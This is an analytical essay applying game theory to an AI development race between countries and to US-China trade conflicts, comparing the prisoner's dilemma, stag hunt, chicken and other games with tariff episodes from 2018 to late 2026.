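A country that holds back alone may lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how it does so. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leader and a follower that is six months behind. When both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for a year and spends it on safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent when both pause for a year. But if only the leader caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late in the race and the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

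These figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent.

### Three inputs on which the models disagree

| Model | Size of the risk | Who suffers | Checking the rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Up to 10, 60 or 90% | Winner only | Players see every move | Deadlock, then stag hunt |
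| Abraham and colleagues | Any cost c | Both | Needed for cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10% in an example | Both | Can be far from perfect | Stag hunt |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% | Both | Left out | Any of several |
| Tan | Any | Both | Unstable near the end | Racing is always better |
| Gan | 10 to 40% | Both | Costly, and harder over time | Prisoner's dilemma |

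Nobody has measured the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues draw their 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. Gan's simulation starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a single country racing at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by AI Futures Project forecasters. Gan also tries 25 percent.

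The game depends on what both governments believe about the risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. In one poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity. Almost none of this evidence comes from China.

Suppose each government thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of doom at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. In the forum post's model, the first government has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will race. The second has the payoffs of a stag hunt, but it will also race if it knows what the first believes.

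### Checking that the other side is holding back

In a stag hunt, a government needs to be confident enough that its rival is holding back. The minimum probability is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The matrix in *The Manhattan Trap* has an error that makes cooperation dominant when the matrix is read in the usual way. Swapping the payoffs in the two mixed cells, where only one side cooperates, gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which fits the paper's text. A government with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

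An example elsewhere in the same paper requires much more certainty about China's restraint. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. To stop, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect, which is true with the payoffs in their matrix. With the odds in their example, inspectors would have to reduce Washington's estimate of the chance that China will build from 20 percent to below 10 percent. Adding the danger of war to the 10 percent risk of losing control would reduce the certainty required.

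In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing even if it is confident the other will hold back. Gan assumes this harder case, with payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. These come from values of 1 for survival and 4 for strategic control, and from catastrophe risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent when neither, one or both countries race. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

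If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, the other country starts racing again and the cheater gets P instead of T. Cheating has no higher expected payoff than cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or about 32 percent. A 32 percent chance would deter a government that maximizes its expected payoff, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

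Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This falls to 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Detecting cheating faster costs more, and after about 19 months monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years.

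The agreement is also harder to keep between closer rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's standard price no agreement is possible even at the start.

With the simulation's own very high risks in the payoffs, P is at first below S. The leader would rather keep waiting than resume a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to respond isn't believable. The agreement holds only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to about month 10.

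Whether inspectors could reach these detection rates depends on what they would have to find. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need data centres large enough for satellites to see, and they suggest whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips as further checks. They also think inspections would reveal few military secrets if countries kept training sites separate from the computers that run their armed forces' AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research as well as on chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can push the frontier forward, so inspectors could monitor both the computing power and the people.

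*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to police AI chips, is less encouraging. It compares three tasks: keeping countries inside the agreement, stopping them from acquiring chips without oversight, and finding hidden computing capacity. Finding hidden capacity is the first to become unworkable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make their own proposal harder to enforce.

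## Whether repetition and bargaining can sustain cooperation

The United States and China trade every year, so each can threaten to close its market if the other does. Whether that threat is enough to sustain cooperation depends on how quickly a government retaliates and how much the other cares about later years. Retaliation may work less well for an AI pause, because if one country breaks it, the other can resume the race, but perhaps too late to catch up.

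### How patient a government has to be

Suppose that two governments play a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. Each keeps its market open until the other restricts trade, and then restricts trade forever. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today. A government that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

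A government that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.5. With 100, 3, 2 and −50, it is about 0.99, because a defector gains 97 at once and then loses only 1 in each later round.

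Rivalry raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that minimum is 0.8 if each government subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. If each subtracts all of it, the minimum reaches 1 and even a very patient government has no reason to cooperate.

### An estimate for China and the European Union

Bonadio, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2026), in *Falling Dominoes*, calculated this minimum for a tariff game between China and the European Union. They asked whether other countries would keep their tariffs low if the United States left the trading system, so they took American policy as given. In their model of 42 economies, cooperating means keeping 2018 tariffs, and defecting means imposing the tariff that is best for one's own country.

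Bonadio and colleagues report that China would gain 2.09 percent in welfare from defecting alone and lose 2.91 percent if every country imposed its own best tariff. The European Union would gain 3.09 percent and lose 4.19 percent. They find that cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.425 for China and 0.433 for the EU, though their rounded welfare figures give 0.418 and 0.424. Removing the United States from world trade raises these minimums only to 0.429 and 0.438.

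Economists usually assume a discount factor of about 0.96 a year, which makes cooperation look easy to sustain. But Bonadio and colleagues warn that politicians may be much less patient. A leader who might lose the next election has reason to favour immediate gains. The economist Xavier Gabaix has proposed an annual factor of 0.5 for people with a limited understanding of the future, which is only slightly above the minimums needed to sustain cooperation for China and the EU.

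The low minimums also depend on a harsh punishment, in which one country's defection starts a tariff war among all 42 economies. If the others raise tariffs only on the defector, China's loss shrinks from 2.91 to 0.30 percent, and the minimum rises to 0.874 for China and 0.848 for the EU. Even this milder punishment assumes that every country joins in, but most of the retaliation against the American tariffs of 2025 came from China.

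### The American figures

The United States has less to lose from Chinese tariffs. In Pujolas and Rossbach's trade model, its payoffs relative to free trade are T = 0.039, R = 0 and P = −0.003 percent of welfare. The minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is therefore 0.039/0.042, or about 0.93.

The required discount factor of 0.93 applies to one retaliation period, the time China takes to respond. If China takes a year, an American government needs a discount factor of 0.93 a year. If China responds within a month, 0.93 is the monthly figure, and the annual one is 0.93 to the twelfth power, or about 0.4. The annual requirement falls because faster retaliation gives the United States less time to benefit from the temptation payoff, T. The annual figure is rough, because the model compares economies that have fully adjusted to a tariff, which takes longer than a month.

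The minimum is high because the punishment is tiny compared with the temptation. Even if the American government didn't discount the future, it would take 13 periods of losing 0.003 percent to cancel a single gain of 0.039 percent.

Because the published figures are rounded, the true minimum discount factor could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.94 per period, or 0.35 to 0.48 a year with a monthly response. A change in the sign of P matters far more. With the payoffs measured from the tariffs of 2014 (T = 0.025 and P = 0.008), the formula gives a minimum of 1.47. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. The same is true starting from free trade if the American government puts even a small weight on China's losses, above about 0.02 on the earlier measure of rivalry.

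China is much easier to deter. Its minimum is 0.019/0.325, or about 0.06, in the smaller version of the model, which has a figure for China's T. The difference comes mostly from the trade imbalance. If trade between the two countries were balanced, the American minimum from free trade would fall from 0.93 to about 0.24.

China can also retaliate by means other than tariffs, such as withholding rare earths. If that reduced US welfare by another 0.05 percent, an invented figure, P would be −0.053 and the American minimum would fall to about 0.42 per period. A government with little power to punish in one market can therefore sustain cooperation there by threatening to retaliate in another.

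### Tit-for-tat and the folk theorem

Under permanent retaliation, a single tariff ends open trade for good. Tit-for-tat is milder because the punishment ends once the rival cooperates again.

Tit-for-tat deters a rival only if two kinds of cheating are unprofitable. Defecting in every round is unprofitable if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), as before. Defecting in every other round, and accepting one round of punishment each time, is unprofitable if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, P and S, both thresholds are 0.5. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.67.

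Carrying out a threat to retaliate can be unattractive. If both governments follow tit-for-tat and one defects once, the other copies it in the next round while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A government patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would usually rather overlook one violation than start this cycle, and its rival may know that.

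Permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat are two of many possible rules. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than P on average. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Some of the equilibria are unequal. If both countries cooperate for two rounds, China alone defects in the third, and the cycle repeats, China averages 3.33 a round and the United States 2.33. Both do better than the 2 they would get from a tariff war, so the threat of a tariff war can sustain the pattern if they are patient enough. The pattern resembles what Americans complained about in the years before 2018. The reverse, in which the United States defects every third round, is just as stable. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it isn't enough to predict whether governments will cooperate or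 on whose terms.

In some models, uncertainty about the other side narrows the range of possible outcomes. *A theory of trade concessions* (Bac and Raff, 1997) studies a repeated tariff game in which neither country knows the other's type. If the countries are patient or trade little with each other, they exchange concessions at once. Otherwise, the outcome depends on their initial beliefs about each other.

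### What goes wrong

All of these rules require a government to know what its rival did. If it notices a violation in any round only with probability q, and punishes permanently once it does, the minimum discount factor rises to

(T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)].

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, repetition can deter a government from violating an agreement only if its discount factor is at least 0.5 when its rival notices every violation. The minimum rises to 0.8 if the rival notices one violation in four, and to 0.91 if it notices one in ten. Repetition therefore restrains tariffs better than it restrains hidden subsidies or informal pressure on companies, which are harder to notice.

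Governments can also wrongly conclude that a rival has broken an agreement, for example by blaming its subsidies for idle factories when the cause is a recession. If governments respond to any violation with permanent retaliation, one such mistake would end open trade.

Shorter punishments limit the damage from mistakes but deter less. With the same payoffs, the minimum discount factor is 0.52 if the punishment lasts four rounds and 0.62 if it lasts two. If it lasts one round, only a government that doesn't discount at all will cooperate. In Bonadio and colleagues' trade model, too, about four periods of punishment work nearly as well as a permanent one.

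The WTO authorises retaliation only after a panel has heard the case. *Sustainable cooperation in international trade* (Mei 2020) cites a study of 426 disputes in which panels took an average of 445 days and only ten met the legal time limits. If China had waited 445 days before retaliating, the US would have needed at least about 0.94 a year from free trade to keep cooperating, compared with 0.41 if China had responded within a month.

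WTO limits on retaliation also make cooperation harder to sustain, because a government that obeys the rules has little power to stop a rival that ignores them. Each member promises not to raise its tariffs above certain maximum rates, called bound rates. Mei applied the formula for the minimum discount factor to nine large economies and the rest of the world. When other countries retaliated only up to their bound rates, the minimum was above 1 for every economy, because each still gained from defecting. When they retaliated with a full trade war, the minimum was well below 1 for every economy.

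Elections shorten the period that leaders care about. On the earlier American figures, if the United States defects from free trade and China responds after one month, the gain from that month takes 13 more months to disappear. A president who cares only about results before leaving office therefore does better by defecting once fewer than 14 months remain. China can foresee this and may defect first.

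The rules also fail when the two sides disagree about who defected first, as Washington and Beijing do. If both governments follow tit-for-tat, each believing the other defected first, each restricts trade in every round because the other did so in the last one. Each thinks the other could end the conflict by stopping.

Either side can end a cycle of tit-for-tat restrictions alone, but it has to keep its market open for two rounds in a row. Suppose Washington opens its market while Beijing is still copying Washington's last restriction. Washington receives the sucker's payoff in that round, and Beijing opens its market in the next. If Washington has gone back to tit-for-tat by then, it copies Beijing's earlier restriction and the retaliation continues. If the two sides agree to open at the same time, neither has to risk opening alone.

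### Tariffs as opening bids

A government may impose tariffs to have something to give up in a negotiation, which has little to do with punishing a defection or profiting from one. Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, defended keeping Trump's China tariffs in 2022 by saying that "a trade negotiator never walks away from leverage". *The United States power based bargaining and the WTO* (2022) cites a similar reading by the economists Aaditya Mattoo and Robert Staiger, who see the trade war as an American switch from negotiating by rules to negotiating by power.

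Hu, Mei and Ni (2025), in *Tariffs as Bargaining Chips*, tested whether this could work by simulating talks between the United States and China in a trade model, starting once from 2017 tariffs and once from the higher 2019 tariffs. The two countries choose tariffs that maximise the product of their gains, after weighting each gain by bargaining power. Hu, Mei and Ni estimate an American weight of between 0.58 and 0.84 out of 1, based on the terms on which China joined the WTO.

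These are percentage changes in welfare from 2017. Where there are two figures, the first is for a weight of 0.58 and the second for 0.84.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at once | 0.011 to 0.016 | 0.008 to 0.003 |
| Tariff war without talks | −0.005 | −0.048 |
| Tariff war, then talks | 0.032 to 0.045 | −0.016 to −0.034 |

In simulations, the United States gains 0.020 to 0.029 percentage points more by imposing tariffs before it negotiates, and China always does worse. In 2017, the average American tariff on Chinese goods was under 3 percent, so the United States had little to offer in return for Chinese cuts. By 2019, the average was over 12 percent. China's tariffs fall to about zero in the deal that follows the tariff war, compared with 2 to 3 percent in the deal without one.

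Bargaining could explain why the United States imposed the tariffs of 2018–19. A prisoner's dilemma over income would not explain them, because they seem to have lowered US income even before China retaliated. A tariff can be worth such a loss as an opening bid if the later deal is good enough.

The extra gain comes only after the deal, so this strategy requires patience too. In a version with one period of tariff war and one of peace, Hu and colleagues find that the United States gains from imposing tariffs first only if its discount factor is above 0.81. If the deal lasts forever, the figures in the table imply that a government with an annual discount factor of 0.96 could wait about 20 years for it, while one with a factor of 0.5 could wait little more than a year. The tariffs were still in place when Biden left office in January 2025, about six and a half years after the first were imposed.

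China could also have made the strategy less attractive. Its retaliatory tariffs were mostly lower than the ones that would have maximised its welfare. Against those higher tariffs, the United States would have gained from the tariff war only with a bargaining weight above 0.55, instead of 0.1. That threshold is just below the estimated range, so the strategy would still work in the model, but only narrowly at the lower end of the range.

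The larger weakness is that Hu and colleagues assume the talks succeed and both sides keep the deal. If tariffs win the United States better terms once, its government could impose them again after signing, and a Chinese government that expects this has less reason to sign. Bargaining can settle how the two countries divide the gains from cooperation, but a deal still needs something to enforce it, such as the threat of retaliation in later rounds.

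The Wilson Center's *The U.S.-China Trade War and the Tariff Weapons* argues instead that, as leverage, tariffs are "best threatened and not used". It blames the stalemate on an American administration that wanted too many contradictory things at once, and argues that a more focused set of demands could have avoided it. This fits the bargaining account too, since a threat that wins concessions without a tariff war saves both sides the cost of one. But China has to believe the threat, and imposing the tariffs is one way to convince it.

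A government that retaliates to restore cooperation can be expected to accept a return to the tariffs that applied before the other side defected, while one that imposes tariffs as an opening bid can be expected to hold out for better terms than it had before.

### American and Chinese students play the game

In *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, 321 students at Chapman University in California and 306 at Wuhan University in China played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma online, in December 2020 or March 2022. Each knew only which country the other player was in. The payoffs were T = 12, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 2, in tokens worth one dollar each in the United States and 1.60 yuan in China.

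Defecting was dominant, yet about half of the players cooperated:

| Players | Cooperated | Average guess of how many of the other side would |
|---|---|---|
| Americans facing Americans | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Americans facing Chinese | 54.4% | 57.3% |
| Chinese facing Chinese | 47.2% | 56.9% |
| Chinese facing Americans | 46.9% | 53.5% |

Overall, 55.8 percent of the Americans and 47.1 percent of the Chinese cooperated. Before adjustment, these rates were almost the same whether or not players faced a foreigner. The gap between the Americans and the Chinese is statistically significant before adjusting for other differences between the groups, but only marginally significant afterward. A 1998 study by Hemesath and Pomponio found that Chinese students cooperated more than Americans, so the gap doesn't look like a fixed national trait.

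Expectations mattered more. For each additional percentage point of cooperation they expected from the other side, Chinese players were 1.2 points more likely to cooperate and American players 0.6 points more likely. The Chinese guessed the American rate almost exactly, while the Americans overestimated the Chinese rate by about ten points, though this error is only marginally significant. Players gave their guesses after they had chosen, so some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices.

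An American facing the Chinese players would have earned about $7.75 on average by defecting and $4.81 by cooperating. Those who cooperated anyway presumably valued something besides money, such as fairness. A player who likes to cooperate with cooperators but hates being exploited ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt, even if the token payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. This would also explain why expectations mattered, since a player who cared only about tokens would defect whatever they expected the other player to do.

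The experiment shows how students respond to payoffs that researchers chose. Nobody sets the payoffs for Washington and Beijing, and the dispute over the model is about what they are. The students also had no voters, no industries lobbying them and no later rounds in which to retaliate. Their choices are not evidence that either government prefers an unanswered tariff to open trade, or open trade to a tariff war.

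## Comparing the candidate games with what the two governments did

Washington's and Beijing's moves since 2018 might show what the two governments prefer, which students' choices in a laboratory can't. The governments have raised tariffs, called truces, withheld goods and agreed to release them again, and each game implies a different pattern of such moves.

### What each game predicts

| Game | What the two governments should do |
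|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma, deadlock | Restrict from the start and keep restricting |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Match each other's moves and return to openness after a fight |
| Stag hunt | The same, but neither restricts first unless it expects the other to |
| Chicken | Threaten each other until one gives way and the other keeps its restrictions |
| Harmony game | Open up whatever the other does |
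| Ultimatum game | One makes an offer and the other accepts it |
| War of attrition | Both bear losses until one gives up |

The last two come from NPR's *Planet Money*, whose hosts considered the ultimatum game, chicken, the war of attrition and the prisoner's dilemma in May 2025. Their guests were Emily Blanchard, a former chief economist at the State Department, and Yun Sun, who directs the China program at the Stimson Center, a security think tank.

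In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. One host offered the other $1 out of $100, and she took it because $1 is better than nothing, though Blanchard said volunteers in experiments usually split the money much more evenly. Blanchard thought Trump's way of talking about trade suggested this game, with the United States making the offer. She didn't think it was the real game, because China could raise its own tariffs instead of just accepting or refusing.

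In a war of attrition, both sides take losses every week until one quits and the other takes the prize. A player is willing to fight one more week if the chance that the rival quits that week, times the value of the prize, is at least as large as the week's loss. Suppose the prize is worth ten weeks of losses to each side. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side then has a 10 percent chance of quitting in any given week. The fight has a 19 percent chance of ending in any given week, including the first, and a 12 percent chance of outlasting the tenth. The length of a trade war is therefore weak evidence for or against this game. Whether one side comes away with the prize is better evidence.

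The hosts played the prisoner's dilemma for money. Each would pay $10 if both stayed silent and $30 if both informed. If only one informed, the informer would pay nothing and the other would pay $100. One host stayed silent and lost $100. Blanchard pointed out that the United States and China play again every year, so each can punish the other later. With these payments, the threat of permanent punishment would deter anyone from informing if they valued next round's money at a third or more of today's.

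### Tariffs and the Phase One deal, 2018–2020

The United States began imposing tariffs in July 2018. By late 2019 it was charging an extra 25 percent on about $250 billion of Chinese goods and 15 percent on about $120 billion more. China retaliated in each round. A truce in December 2018 collapsed the following May, and on January 15, 2020, the two governments signed the Phase One agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The United States halved the 15 percent tariff and kept the 25 percent one. China then bought far less than promised, though the pandemic makes it hard to tell whether it meant to comply.

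The economist Mohamed El-Erian (2018) asked near the start whether the tariffs were posturing that would lead to freer and fairer trade or the beginning of a trade war. The Phase One deal had a little of both. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, neither government would have given anything up, but the United States gave up so little that the deal is only weak evidence against those games. Chicken fits about as well. China gave way on paper, since it made the large promises while most American tariffs stayed, but it kept many of its own tariffs and didn't buy the goods it had promised to buy.

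The New York University business professor Arun Sundararajan expected the American tariffs to stay. As quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Arun Sundararajan explains the dynamics involved in the US-China trade war* (2018), he argued that the United States does best to tax Chinese imports whether or not China responds, because Washington makes money either way. In game theory terms, he claimed that defecting is the dominant strategy. American buyers paid nearly all of the tariffs, which weakens his reason, but his forecast held up for six years because Biden also kept them.

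### The 145 percent tariffs of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced a "reciprocal" tariff of 34 percent on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had imposed earlier that year. China retaliated, Trump retaliated in turn, and within days the American rate was 145 percent and the Chinese rate 125 percent. The Economist's *Stopgap tariff deals do not mean Donald Trump’s trade war is over* called the result in effect an embargo. On May 11, negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut both rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days, to 30 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China.

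The cut left each side's tariffs about ten percentage points higher than on April 1. Islam, in the BBC analysis *US and China deal is significant*, explained that the deal cancelled the tit-for-tat increases but only lowered the 34 percent tariff to 10 percent.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and deadlock clearly fail to explain what the two governments did with tariffs above 100 percent, because players in those games would have kept them. Sundararajan's forecast also fails at these rates, although it still holds for the 30 percent tariff that the United States kept.

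The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both predict the matching tariff increases and the joint retreat, but they differ over the first move. A government in a stag hunt does not want to restrict trade with an open partner, so the April tariffs fit that game only if Washington thought China was already closed. American trade officials do think so, because of China's subsidies and its rules for foreign companies. The events of April 2025 can therefore distinguish the two games if the policies of 2017 are taken as the starting point, but not if the officials' view is accepted.

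Chicken was the most common description in the media, according to Sun, and she thought it suited the two leaders because both needed to look unyielding at home. In the simplest version of chicken, one driver swerves and the other wins. In Geneva both governments gave way, cutting tariffs by the same number of percentage points. Chicken can also produce that outcome. If the players randomise and the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, each defects half the time, so both give way in a quarter of plays.

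Sun preferred the war of attrition. She argued that China had prepared for one since 2018 by rebuilding its supply chains, and that Chinese companies had learned to ship through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. American shops would run short of goods quickly, while China would lose its export industry only gradually. Beijing also faced less pressure from public opinion, whereas American stock and bond markets reacted at once. This would explain why Washington was ready to talk after less than six weeks. Whether the United States lost depends on what the prize was. Washington gave up without winning a change in Chinese policy, but if the prize was a higher tariff than before, both sides won it, with an increase of ten percentage points each.

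Blanchard offered three explanations for an escalation that ended near where it began. The administration may have thought it was playing an ultimatum game and found out otherwise. It may have known it was in a prisoner's dilemma but underestimated what the tariffs would cost. Or tariffs may be a small part of a larger contest that neither side is trying to win through trade. The second explanation implies that Washington wouldn't return to such high tariffs once it knew the cost, and the third implies that the conflict would continue by other means. Both implications held up over the following year.

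### Rare earths and the truce of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, the dispute over chips and rare earths spread to tariffs. The United States issued its rule on affiliates of listed companies on September 29, and China announced its package of controls on October 9. The next day Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 percent from November 1, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since April. The market strategist Marc Chandler, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that either the truce was over or the moves were part of the bargaining before Trump and Xi met. El-Erian had asked much the same question seven years earlier.

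This time the two governments bargained. When the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the United States suspended its rule on affiliates and lowered the additional tariff on Chinese goods from 30 to 20 percent. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy soybeans. Trump's 100 percent tariff never took effect.

Tit-for-tat describes these five weeks well, since each side imposed one restriction and then both returned to cooperation. A stag hunt in which each government feared the other's next move also describes them well. But the terms also suggest chicken, because the United States withdrew its threat and cut a tariff it had charged since May, while most of what China gave up was controls it had announced three weeks earlier. China had created a bargaining chip and traded it for something of value, as the United States may have done with its 2018 tariffs.

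Sun's forecast from that May is a better test than any explanation fitted afterwards. She doubted that either side would want tariffs above 100 percent again and expected many smaller escalations in particular sectors. She also suspected that China would exploit the pressure that markets and consumers put on Trump. Events in October 2025 matched all three expectations, except that Trump did threaten a tariff of that size. Fortune noted at the time that a government shutdown and farmers' lost soybean sales may have given China an opening. Sun's forecast doesn't favor one game, because a player would look for the rival's weak points in chicken, a war of attrition or repeated bargaining.

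### Courts, summits and a $30 billion exchange

In early 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the two 10 percent tariffs that made up the truce rate, ruling that the emergency law Trump had used to impose them didn't allow it. This was an unusual test, because American tariffs fell without the administration choosing to lower them. In a harmony game, the administration would have left them off. Instead, in March it opened new Section 301 investigations as a way to restore them, and China responded with investigations of its own.

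China Briefing's *US-China Relations in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026) reports that in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Beijing to accept the restored tariffs "as long as they don't go higher". China's commerce ministry then asked Washington to keep them at or below the level agreed in Busan. So the two governments were negotiating over a tariff ceiling rather than free trade. China also kept its own additional tariff of 10 percent. A strict tit-for-tat player would have removed it once the American tariffs were gone, unless it expected them to come back, as Washington had said they would.

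When Trump visited Beijing on May 14–15, the two sides agreed in principle to set up a Board of Trade and to negotiate lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They published the product lists on September 28, after Xi's visit to Washington. The lists include American hair products and Chinese toys, according to AP's *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). The Chinese list also covers farm goods of which China imported about $17 billion in 2024. Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026) reports U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's statement that the negotiators had left sensitive items aside and that the talks didn't cover advanced American chips.

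The two sides' amounts are equal in dollars, but $30 billion is about 6 percent of what the United States bought from China in 2017 and almost a fifth of what China bought from the United States that year. The exchange fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since each side opens only if the other does. It also counts against deadlock, at least for toys and hair products, because a deadlock player would not have wanted the deal.

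But the deal wasn't in force two months later. On November 26, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said he hoped the United States would speed up its internal procedures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

### The truce and the chip rule of November 2026

The one-year truce from Busan would have ended on November 10, 2026. In September, Bessent announced a two-month extension, and Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that China carried out its side on November 9. China's suspension of its 24 percent tariff and other measures, including export controls on certain critical minerals, now runs until January 10, 2027. China also said it would adjust its tariffs depending on what Washington did under Section 301. The Board of Trade held its first official meeting that Friday, according to EconoTimes'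 *Trump Says U.S.-China Board of Trade Has Brought Greater Balance* (2026).

Three days after that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence to import advanced American chips, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Data centres anywhere need a licence to sell large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China condemned the rule and promised any countermeasures necessary. Trump landed in Shenzhen hours later and met Xi that Thursday. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that their talks produced no tariff changes.

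The timing doesn't fit a stag hunt well, because Washington tightened a restriction during a truce, a few days after China had renewed its side of it. China's draft controls on AI technology, published a month earlier, might explain the American move, but they had no obvious American trigger themselves. Both moves look more like T > R, where a government gains more by restricting than by cooperating when its partner cooperates. That could be a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the punishment is too weak, or deadlock over technology alone.

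Washington was more careful on tariffs. On November 25, USTR proposed the replacement tariffs it had been preparing. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that most Chinese goods would face up to 20 percent, the rate from the 2025 truce, including an existing duty over forced labour. Some goods would face no more than 10 percent, and products on the American half of the $30 billion lists would be exempt. China's commerce ministry opposed the plan the next day and reserved the right to respond, but it acknowledged the exemption. As of December 3, none of the proposed tariffs had taken effect.

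The same proposal contains something close to an ultimatum game, though not with China. Vietnam's tariff rate would be 35 percent, or 20 percent if it signs a trade agreement with the United States. On the same condition, India's rate would fall from 25 to 17 percent and Singapore's from 20 to 10. These smaller partners have little power to retaliate and face a higher tariff if they refuse. According to China Money Network, China's 20 percent is an "agreement rate" that USTR says could rise if the talks go badly, but China can retaliate with tariffs or limits on magnet exports.

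### Scoring the games

The scores below are judgements about how well each game's usual pattern matches each episode.

| Game | 2018–20 | April–May 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Tariffs in 2026 | Technology in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Partly | No | No | Partly | Fits |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Partly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly |
| Stag hunt | Partly | Partly | Fits | Fits | No |
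| Chicken | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| War of attrition | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ultimatum game | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harmony game | No | No | No | No | No |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma scores best, but few histories could have counted against it, because patient players can sustain almost any pattern in it, including long stretches of restriction. Chicken and the one-shot games predict a narrower range of outcomes, so they were easier to contradict.

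The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and deadlock share a row because they differ only in whether the governments would welcome an enforceable deal. The two governments have proposed such a deal for $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they hadn't finalised it by November. Their talks left out advanced chips. This fits a dilemma over toys and a deadlock over chips, but it also fits a dilemma over both if nobody can design a chip agreement that either side would trust.

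The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are hardest to tell apart when both sides watch each other closely, as they usually do with tariffs. They are easier to tell apart when a government could impose restrictions without being caught or punished, because only in the prisoner's dilemma would it gain by doing so while the other side cooperates. China's shortfall on its Phase One purchases might be evidence for the prisoner's dilemma, and so might its shortfall on some farm goods in 2026, but a government can miss a purchase target without intending to cheat.

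Since 2018, no American administration has chosen to return to the tariffs of 2017, and when the courts struck down some tariffs, the administration set about replacing them. Above roughly 20 or 30 percent, each increase brought retaliation and then a joint cut. A single game with "tariff" and "no tariff" as its moves can't produce both lasting lower tariffs and joint cuts to higher ones. The two governments seem to treat tariffs below that level as settled and to play tit-for-tat over anything higher.

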